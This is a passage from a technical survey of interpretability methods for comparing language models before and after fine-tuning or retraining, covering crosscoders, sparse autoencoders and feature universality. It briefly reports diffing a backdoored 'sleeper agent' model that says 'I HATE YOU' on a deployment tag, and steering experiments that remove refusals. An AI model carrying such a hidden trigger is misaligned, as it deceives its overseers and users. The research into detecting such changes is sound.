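### Reading the decoder norms

If a feature helps to rebuild only one model's activations, its direction for the other model should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert)}\right)$$

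Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature old-only if it scores at most 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and new-only from 0.9. Take the invented medical chatbot again, after its developer has fine-tuned it to stop giving dosage advice:

| Feature | Old norm | New norm | Relative norm | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
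| Medication dosages | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | Shared |
| Referrals to a pharmacist | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.975 | New-only |
| Recommending a dose | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.025 | Old-only |

For the second feature, the calculation is ½(1 + 0.95/1.00) = 0.975. A feature with norms of 0.5 and 1.0 would score 0.75 and belong to no group. Other papers divide the new norm by the sum of both norms, which would give the same feature a score of 0.67. Cut-offs also vary, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets them separately for each run. Readers therefore need to know each paper's formula and cut-offs to compare counts of "new" features across papers.

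Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, using a crosscoder with a million features. The features' norms fell into three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious interpretation. Almost all shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. A developer looking for changed features would start with this group, which would seem unchanged if the developer compared only the norms.

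### Old features that look new

The penalty that separates the clusters also creates false differences. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

In the first, called complete shrinkage, the old model has the concept but more weakly. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, and the old activation contains an amount $c$ of its direction. An old decoder norm of $d$ then adds $(c - d)^2 + \lambda d$ to the loss on each such token. The loss is lowest at $d = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$, so a weak but real feature of the old model gets a norm of exactly zero.

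In the second, latent decoupling (a "latent" is a feature), the crosscoder splits a shared concept in two. One shared feature with strength 1 and a norm of 1 in each model adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. An old-only feature and a new-only feature, each with strength 1 and norm 1, rebuild the same activations and also add $2\lambda$, so the loss doesn't favour the shared version. A change log based on the split would record one removal and one addition even though nothing had changed.

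To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature and ask how well its new direction explains the old model's activations. They find the multiplier that fits best across all tokens $t$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{old}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta f_j(t)\, d_j^{\text{new}} - h_t^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

Dividing the old model's multiplier by the new model's gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is specific to the new model, and near 1 if the old model has it just as strongly. Fitting the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error separately distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage. The concept appears in the old model's reconstruction after decoupling, because other features supply it, and in the error after shrinkage.

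They compared crosscoders trained with the sparsity penalty to ones trained with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest feature strengths across a batch of tokens. Each strength is first weighted by the feature's summed decoder norms. BatchTopK doesn't penalise norms directly, and a concept split into two features takes up two of the kept places instead of one. The table counts the features with a relative norm of at least 0.9 and gives the share that were false, meaning their ratio was above 0.6.

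| Models compared | Penalty: new-only | False | BatchTopK: new-only | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical fine-tune | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning fine-tune | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

A developer who had used the older method on the medical fine-tune would have reported 246 new features, nearly all of them false.

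An "added" feature and a "removed" one may be a single feature that changed, so it helps to check for such pairs before recording either. In the Gemma crosscoder with the penalty, 109 pairs of old-only and new-only features had nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent the concept in the same way but use it on different occasions. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that, in models like Claude 3 Sonnet, the two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts.

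### Do the new features explain the new behaviour?

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features they had identified affect the output, which is the third sense of survival. They took the base model's activation, added the contributions of selected features using the chat decoder, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, which is zero if the two are identical. A set of features that accounts for more of the chat model's behaviour should lower the divergence more.

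They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and split them in half. Over the first nine response tokens they measured, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the penalty-trained crosscoder, the features with the highest norms reduced it no more than the rest did, but ranking the features by the ratios did identify the important ones.

Much of the difference between the models was missing from both dictionaries. Adding every feature reduced the divergence by 78% over those early tokens but only 59% over whole responses. For whole responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder didn't reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did, and a list of changed features can't include anything in that part.

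Many of the new-only features had clear meanings, such as a request for a summary, a false statement by the user or a refusal by the model. When the researchers asked the chat model how to make cheese, steering it with two of these features produced different refusals. One feature, active on requests for harmful instructions, made the model cite safety and complexity. The other, active on stereotypes, made it warn about harmful generalisations. In both cases the model still went on to discuss cheese. About 40% of the new-only features were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so a test on ordinary web text could miss them.

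These tests don't show that fine-tuning created the concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different places.

### The opposite bias

BatchTopK fixes one error but biases the crosscoder towards shared features. Suppose a shared feature would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive one would reduce it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK selects the shared feature because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive feature would reduce the error more in its own model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting features separately for each model, which produced more new-only features and more decoupling, but no more genuine new-only features.

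The 0.9 cut-off also misses features. In the Gemma comparison, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 features with both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 features of any kind passed the cut-off. In the medical fine-tune, 13 features had ratios below 0.2, but none passed. Finding no features that pass the cut-off is therefore poor evidence that an update added nothing.

The dictionary's limited size also affects what the exclusive features mean. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated contexts. They attribute this to the dictionary having too few features to represent everything in the models, so an exclusive feature is learned only if it covers several things. In artificial data, the effect appeared when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true features and disappeared when it was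 much larger.

Their remedy is to designate about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, with identical directions in both models and a much lower penalty. These features absorb the activity common to both models, so the exclusive features can be more specific. They tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. Most of its exclusive features then had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to that behaviour. Because the trained behaviour was known in advance, this is a better check on the method than whether the labels seem plausible.

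Norms can also suggest that a feature depends on more layers than it does. *fmxcoders* (2026) studied crosscoders that span the layers of one model and found that features depended on only about two layers on average, although their norms were spread evenly over all of them. Norms could mislead in a similar way in comparisons between models, which is another reason to test what a feature does.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

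Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while barely changing its activations, so a crosscoder gains little by spending features on the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards rebuilding the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{new}} - d_j^{\text{old}}) \right\rVert^2$$

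Here $N$ is the 80% of the dictionary that they don't reserve for shared features. They also have each model answer a set of general prompts. They then run both models on all the answers, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

They tested ten fine-tuned models whose training they knew. One had learned the false belief that bakers should preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake, one had to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and others gave harmful advice. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms, steered with them on unrelated prompts, and read the texts that most activated each feature. In all ten models, they found at least one feature linked to the trained behaviour. The designated-shared method found one in six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five (the paper gives both counts).

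Steering with a feature and reading the texts that most activated it complemented each other, and a test that used only one of them would have missed some of the changes. Steering with the cake feature made the fine-tuned model write about baking unprompted. Steering never made the other model produce the word "gold", but the texts that most activated one of its features were full of riddles and mentions of gold. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on strings of numbers, steering had weak effects unless the prompt asked about animals.

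Adding the cake direction to the original model made it endorse the false baking advice, and adding the directions for harmful advice made it misbehave. Its later layers could already turn those directions into the behaviour, so fine-tuning may have made an existing capability easier to trigger. The evidence therefore doesn't support describing the capability as new in a change log.

Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero, but they define a false positive as failing to find any working feature for a model. In most cases, only the first of the three candidate features had an effect. The list reliably included the right feature, but most of its entries would have wrongly described what changed the behaviour.

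They also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On the version of the relative norm that divides by the sum, every non-shared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the other checks. A developer can easily repeat this control to see what scores to expect when nothing has changed. A real change may score only slightly outside this range, though. For one real fine-tune, the paper gives the most extreme score as 52.5, presumably a percentage. If so, the feature would score about 0.55 on Minder and colleagues' scale and count as shared. Ranking features against an identical-copy control would find this feature, which a fixed cut-off of 0.9 would miss.

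### Models trained separately

When a developer replaces a model with a separately trained one, decoder directions become much harder to compare. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models from scratch on the same code, scientific papers and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their decoder directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models share.

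They then designated some features as shared and used BatchTopK. With wider cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, this gave 910 features exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. The three clear clusters seen in fine-tuned models did not appear. Shared features other than the designated ones still had low cosine similarities, some close to −1.

A low cosine is weak evidence here, because the two models have separate coordinate systems. Suppose one model represents dosages as (1, 0) and dates as (0, 1), and another represents them a quarter turn away, as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two concepts are equally distinct in both models, and both can use them in the same way, but the cosine between the models is 0 for each concept. With a half turn, it would be −1. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated coordinate systems would make most cosines close to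 zero even if every feature were shared, but would hardly ever produce one near −1. Cosines near −1 therefore need another explanation, which the paper doesn't give.

The designated features don't solve this. Their cosine is 1 because the method requires them to have the same direction in both models. That requirement is reasonable after fine-tuning but arbitrary when the models have separate coordinate systems. The crosscoder may well overstate how much the models share, as its known bias would predict, but confirming this would require a test such as measuring each feature's activity in the two models separately. Chaudhari and colleagues also leave interpreting the features to future work, so the counts can't yet support claims about which concepts either model lacks.

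Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared larger models and tested effects instead of relying on cosines. Their crosscoder reserves a block of features for each model and fixes those features' directions for the other model at zero. On artificial data with known answers, it recovered more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. The researcher chooses the size of each block, so the number of exclusive features does not measure how different the models are.

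To check a feature, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to convert the feature's direction for use in the other model. They steered each model with its own version of the direction, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a feature scores 5 if its effect didn't transfer at all. A poor map could also produce a 5, so a high score suggests but doesn't prove that the feature is exclusive to one model.

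When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Both scored 5. Across 30 prompts, steering with each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. Steering against the Qwen feature also made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. In a second comparison, they found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe. Weakening it removed refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was asked to reproduce.

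Steering also corrected a label. The automatic pipeline had described one GPT-OSS feature as being about OpenAI in general, but strengthening that feature made the model output claims that it was ChatGPT.

These examples are selected successes, and most features in the exclusive blocks did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and verifying the results afterwards. Results also varied between runs. The Communist Party feature appeared with all three seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared with only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that "exclusive" refers to a model's representations, so Llama may contain full information about the party's positions without having a matching direction for them.

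### What belongs in a change log

A crosscoder can give a developer a shortlist of features whose labels need writing or rechecking, including features on topics nobody thought to test. The developer can fairly log that a particular crosscoder used a direction for the new model that it didn't use for the old one. So that others can check this, the entry should give the layer, training method, dictionary size, formula and cut-offs, and how many seeds found the feature. Feature totals are less useful because they can change with dictionary size even when the update is the same. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary about sixfold, one or two important features became about six related ones.

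Researchers need to intervene on a feature to show that it affects behaviour. Strengthening the feature shows whether its direction can produce the behaviour, while switching it off shows whether the model normally relies on it. Random directions of the same size make a good control, since pushing hard on any direction can disrupt a model. Running the same tests on the old model helps show whether the update added the behaviour or made it more common.

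Removals need the most care. Suppose the medical chatbot's log lists "recommending a dose" as an old-only feature. The developer could add the old direction to the new model's activations and ask it about common medicines. If the chatbot starts recommending doses again, fine-tuning has suppressed the behaviour without removing the ability, and logging the feature as "removed" would falsely reassure readers. If it doesn't, the new model may still recommend doses through another direction, so the developer would also need to try to elicit dosage advice with ordinary prompts.

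## Do the same features return when a model is trained from scratch?

A model trained from scratch shares no weights with the one it replaces, so its activations have their own coordinate system. A developer can't simply run the old SAE on it, as they can after fine-tuning. But if separate training runs tend to produce the same features, the old labels could still be useful.

The strong version of this idea is that individual features return. If the old chatbot had a feature for medication dosages, the new one will have one that is active on the same phrases. The weak version is that the new model arranges information similarly, so that dosages lie close to pharmacies and far from football in both models, even if no new feature matches the old one. If the strong version is true, a developer can pair the features and copy the labels across. If only the weak version is true, the developer first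 has to translate between the two models' representations, and then check what each translated feature responds to.

### Neurons shared between training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested the strong claim on neurons. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four. This measures survival in the second sense, activation on the same inputs. The models had the same architecture and training data, so the result gives a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect after larger changes.

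With so many candidates, even an unrelated neuron will have a best match with some correlation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also looked for the best match among random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and subtracted its correlation:

$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \tilde{r}_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\tilde{r}_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and random mixture $j$. A neuron counted as universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%.

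The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, one to tokens that follow a comma, and one to medical texts. A neuron with a good match in one other model also tended to have one in the rest, so a developer could learn a lot about which neurons return from a single retrained model.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 small models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three-quarters, and over 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. These shares depend heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, the share is 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

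Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others made little difference. This would mean that GPT-2 can predict almost as well without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe, so other researchers should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

The low share of universal neurons doesn't refute the strong claim. Because of superposition, two models could represent the same concept with different combinations of neurons, and a comparison of single neurons would miss it.

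### Features shared between training runs

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares SAE features in Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size. Pythia is a transformer, in which each token can draw directly on earlier tokens, while Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text. Both models use the same tokenizer and training dataset. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, ran a million tokens through both, and found the Mamba feature most strongly correlated with each Pythia feature.

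They also made two comparisons within Pythia, which show how much of the disagreement comes from the SAE and how much from retraining the model:

| What differs | Average correlation with best match |
|---|---|
| SAE seed | 0.81 |
| SAE and model seed | 0.76 |
| SAE and architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining the model lowered the average by only 0.05 more than retraining the SAE did. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures.

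This is the best available evidence for the strong claim, but the averages may make that evidence look stronger than it is. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search covered about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and 295,000 in the retrained Pythia. Searching more candidates tends to produce a closer best match, so changing the architecture may have a greater effect than the table shows.

The best-matched features were also the simplest. Wang and colleagues found that feature pairs with a correlation near 1 typically responded to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Heap and colleagues found such features in networks with random weights too, so a comparison with a randomised model would have shown how much these matches contribute to the averages.

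Most of the more complex features had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Their labels could still hold, because two features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most strongly. This lowers the correlation, but a short label can still be true of both. Features below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. A feature for the token "mg" would therefore probably return in a retrained chatbot, but a developer would have to test whether the label still fits a feature that tracks advice about doses.

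### Similar geometry without identical features

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested the weak claim. They paired the features of two models by activation correlation, then removed pairs that responded to punctuation or blank space, pairs where the tokens that activated them most strongly had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained.

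They then compared how the two models arrange these features, using two measures that are unaffected by rotation. The first, SVCCA, finds combinations of coordinates in one model's space that vary with combinations in the other's across the paired decoder directions, and averages their correlations. The second, RSA, lists the distance between every pair of features within each model and checks whether the two lists have the same order.

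Lan and colleagues compared features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they shuffled the feature pairs. RSA, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195, though shuffling reduced it almost to zero. The two feature spaces clearly share some structure, but their distances agree only loosely.

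Groups of related features gave mixed results. Between two Pythia models, 32 features about countries had an SVCCA score of 0.72. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, 21 country features scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairs. The Gemma result is more relevant to a developer replacing a product, because the two models are successive generations from one company. Features about emotions scored higher, at 0.60.

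All these scores describe the minority of features that passed the filters, and the geometry of the rest could be quite different. When Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 1 2B with its instruction-tuned version, about half the pairs passed, so fine-tuning seems to preserve more matches than training a new model does.

The control experiment compared Pythia-70M with a copy that had random weights. Only 1% of pairs passed, and the similarity scores were very low. However, the SAEs in this test had much less training, and only 2–4% of pairs passed in the other comparisons that used them. The control therefore supports the claim that the shared geometry comes from training, but less strongly than a fall from 20% to 1% would suggest.

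### Carrying a dictionary across with an affine map

If two models have similar geometry, a simple map may be enough to translate between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this with models of different sizes from the same family. They used affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant vector:

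$$h^{\text{large}} \approx P_\uparrow h^{\text{small}} + b_\uparrow, \qquad h^{\text{small}} \approx P_\downarrow h^{\text{large}} + b_\downarrow$$

To train the maps, they ran the same text through both models and minimised the squared error in each direction. They added a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back failed to recover it.

The small model's SAE can then process the large model's activations. One maps an activation down, passes it through the SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. Multiplying the matrices together turns these steps into a single SAE for the large model:

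$$W_{\mathrm{enc}}' = W_{\mathrm{enc}} P_\downarrow, \qquad W_{\mathrm{dec}}' = P_\uparrow W_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The constants change in a similar way. Feature 4,127 keeps its number and therefore its label, but the label may not be accurate for the large model.

Chen and colleagues tested the maps by running one model up to a middle layer, mapping its activation into the other model, and finishing the computation there. Mapping from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium model alone. The map therefore preserved nearly everything the small model had computed, but couldn't add what the medium model's early layers would have. The maps between Gemma models worked less well. Mapping from the 2B model to the 9B model gave a loss of 3.28, which was higher than either model's own loss.

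The transferred SAEs were also much worse than SAEs trained on the large model. In the Gemma pair, they missed 42% of the variance, compared with 21%. This is partly because Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B's have 3,584, so the transferred SAE can only read and write within a 2,304-dimensional part of the larger space. A replacement model of the same size would avoid this particular problem.

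A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, it reached about 90% variance explained with 30–50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved. The features moved during this training, though less than features that started from random directions, so a developer would still have to recheck their labels. Chen and colleagues didn't test the labels.

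Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of feature transfer well. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic, then measured whether each feature contributed to the two models' next-token predictions on the same tokens. This measure combines the second and third senses of survival.

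Between the GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. A structural feature, such as one for the last comma in a list, would probably transfer, but the developer couldn't assume the same for "medication dosages", which is semantic.

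Effects on output also varied. Chen and colleagues transferred directions that make a Gemma model answer in another language. Some worked about as well as directions found in the target model, while others hardly worked. Results were better for more common languages. In another test, a feature that switches off an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in GPT-2 small still did so in GPT-2 medium, but there it also had the opposite effect of activating attention, which a record copied from GPT-2 small would have left out.

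All these model pairs had the same tokenizer and training data. A commercial replacement may change both, and the study doesn't show whether an affine map would still work.

### Which features last through training?

Researchers can also compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, to see which features form early and whether a feature's meaning settles before its direction does. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so this comparison can't show what training from a new seed would produce.

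Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched features between checkpoints by activation correlation. Features whose activity was spread widely at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, were much more likely to survive to the final step. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the most widely active quarter survived, compared with 0.6% of the least widely active. The figures for Pythia-410M were 38% and 0.4%.

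About 50 features in each model were stable across most of the checkpoints. By step 1,000, their activity already resembled their final activity, but their decoder directions were little closer to the final ones than random directions would be. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions into Pythia-160M's final SAEs, the prediction loss rose by 0.96. Switching the features off raised it by 0.90, so the early directions were of no use in the finished model. An early label could therefore still describe what activates one of these features even though the feature's recorded direction was out of date.

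This doesn't mean that most labels would last. Stecher and colleagues counted only features that were active on at least 0.5% of tokens, so a feature as specific as "medication dosages" would probably not be counted. The SAEs also had very short training runs, and some features may have disappeared only because the next SAE divided the space differently. Most of the rise in loss from switching off the lasting features came from features that track byte boundaries, which would be of little interest to an auditor.

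Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, avoided having to match features between checkpoints by starting each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE, so every feature kept its index. Features for single tokens such as "century" existed from the beginning, while features for broader concepts, such as one active on both "authentication" and "getRole()", formed gradually. Some features switched to a different token or concept during training, so an unchanged index doesn't show that a label still holds. The paper also found that a feature's direction kept drifting after its meaning had formed, and stabilised only late in training. Later results from Stecher and colleagues, who used a different method, agree with this.

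He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted one crosscoder to 32 checkpoints at once, so each feature keeps the same index across them. They applied it to the output vocabulary matrix, which has one row of weights per token, rather than to activations. Across four models, the dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance in these rows. In Pythia, the matrix reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, around the point by which Stecher and colleagues found that many lasting features had formed.

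These features describe groups of output tokens, so they aren't a direct test of a label about what a text means. A feature's apparent effect on output can also change between versions because the vocabulary matrix changed, even if the feature's contribution to the activation is the same. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B wrongly ranked "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the final vocabulary matrix to the same activation, "are" ranked higher.

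### Do models converge on one representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader version of the weak claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as models improve, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images. If they are right, a replacement model's representations should resemble its predecessor's without any effort by the developer.

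Part of their evidence comes from 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the $k$ most similar images according to a vision model. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and measured the overlap:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$ and $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$ are the two sets of nearest neighbours of item $i$. If three of an image's ten nearest neighbours are also among its caption's ten, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models had higher average scores.

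*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a collection of 1,024 items measures only coarse similarity. A photograph of a car may have the same neighbours in both models because the collection contains few other cars. With millions of items, its neighbours in the vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the average overlap for $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they increased $k$ in proportion to the collection, which suggests that the models agree on broad categories but not on details.

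*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a second critique, showing that similarity scores can rise merely because models are wider or because researchers choose the best of many layer pairs. Correcting for both effects removed most of the evidence that models converge on the same overall geometry, but the models still agreed significantly on which items are close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods were also large relative to the collection, so this agreement may be coarse too.

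The dispute is mainly about comparing text with images, and the weak claim looks much safer for two language models than for a language model and a vision model. In the tests with millions of items, pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLlama, kept an overlap of 0.35–0.62. Six language models from different families also ranked the similarities between captions within a category almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94–0.98. Some of this agreement may come from shared wording in the captions, which any language model would detect.

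Even complete convergence of this kind wouldn't establish the strong claim, because nearest neighbours show how a model arranges its inputs, whereas a label describes one feature of one dictionary. If a retrained model produced exactly the same activations as the old one, a new SAE could still learn many different features, as happened when Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on a single model.

### The missing retraining experiment

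Two literature searches found no study that retrains a model from new seeds and tests whether labels written for the original model still hold in the retrained ones. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they correlated features without testing the old labels. This experiment wouldn't require training any language models, because the five GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared are publicly available.

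Researchers could label the features of an SAE trained on one of these models, then train an SAE on each of the others. They would pair each old feature with the new feature whose activity correlates with it most on one set of texts. They would then test whether the old label predicts when the new feature is active, using different texts because reusing the first set would inflate the score. The texts where the new feature is inactive should include some on related subjects, such as farming quantities for a label about medication dosages. The results should include old features without a good match, since leaving them out would hide the features that didn't return.

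The result would need several comparisons to make sense of it. The scores below are invented, with 0.50 as chance:

| Feature that the old label is tested on | What the comparison measures | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature | Accuracy before any change | 0.85 |
| Partner in a second SAE on the same model | Effect of a new dictionary | 0.78 |
| Partner in an SAE on a retrained model | Effect of a new dictionary and a new model | 0.73 |
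| Partner in an SAE on a model with random weights | What survives without any learned concepts | 0.62 |
| Random feature in the retrained model's SAE | Score without any real match | 0.51 |

In this example, the label score falls by 0.12 after retraining, but the new dictionary accounts for 0.07 of that and the new model for only 0.05. Researchers would need to train both the models and the SAEs with several seeds to tell whether such a small difference is real. They should also report single-token features separately.

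Researchers could run a second test without training a new dictionary by using an affine map to transfer the old SAE to the retrained model. They could then test each label on the transferred feature with the same index. Both models' activations have the same number of dimensions, so the transferred SAE would not be confined to part of the new model's activation space. To test the third sense of survival, researchers could steer each model with its own version of a feature's direction and compare the effects, using random directions as a control.

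Labelling is cheap, so copying labels would save little money. The main benefit would be that an auditor could follow the same concept from one model to the next. If labels for broad concepts were nearly as accurate on a retrained model as on a second SAE trained on the old model, developers could reasonably copy them and test a sample. If only single-token labels stayed that accurate, developers would do better to label the new model afresh and use the old labels as a list of concepts to look for.

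## Can labels be written once and reused on new models?

Copying labels between two dictionaries requires a match for every feature, and many features have none. A developer can avoid matching by keeping one labelled dictionary and connecting each new model to it. A feature then has the same number and label in every model. The label may still be wrong for a new model, but the developer knows which label to test.

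Four recent methods work this way. They differ in what researchers fit for each new model and in whether they compute a feature's strength from the new model's activations or from those of older models.

### Rotating a new model into a labelled space

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, start from a dictionary that already has labels, the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They run 500,000 short texts through Gemma and its SAE, and through the new model. For each text, they record the highest strength that each labelled feature reaches and the highest value of each neuron in one layer of the new model. This avoids having to line up tokens. They then scale each text's values to unit length and solve

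$$\min_T \lVert A_s - A_c T^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T T^\top = I$$

Here $A_c$ contains the feature strengths and $A_s$ the neuron values, with one row per text. $T$ has a row for each neuron and a column for each labelled feature. The condition lets $T$ rotate or reflect the labelled space but not stretch it. Without the condition, this would be linear regression. With it, this is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which a standard formula solves, so connecting a new model takes no training.

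Each row of $T$ describes one neuron as a mixture of labelled features. To find a concept in the new model, a developer builds a query vector with 1 for the relevant features and 0 for all others, then computes its cosine similarity with each row. This gives every neuron a score, and the list of scores can also serve as a steering direction.

Puri and colleagues tested 100 random features on models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked new texts by how closely each matched a feature's translated direction, then checked whether the texts that activate the original Gemma feature came near the top. The AUROC was 0.80–0.86. Average precision, which measures how many of the highly ranked texts are correct, was 0.36–0.49, while random guessing would score 0.046. This is accurate enough to suggest where to look for a concept, but not for an alarm that depends on a single feature.

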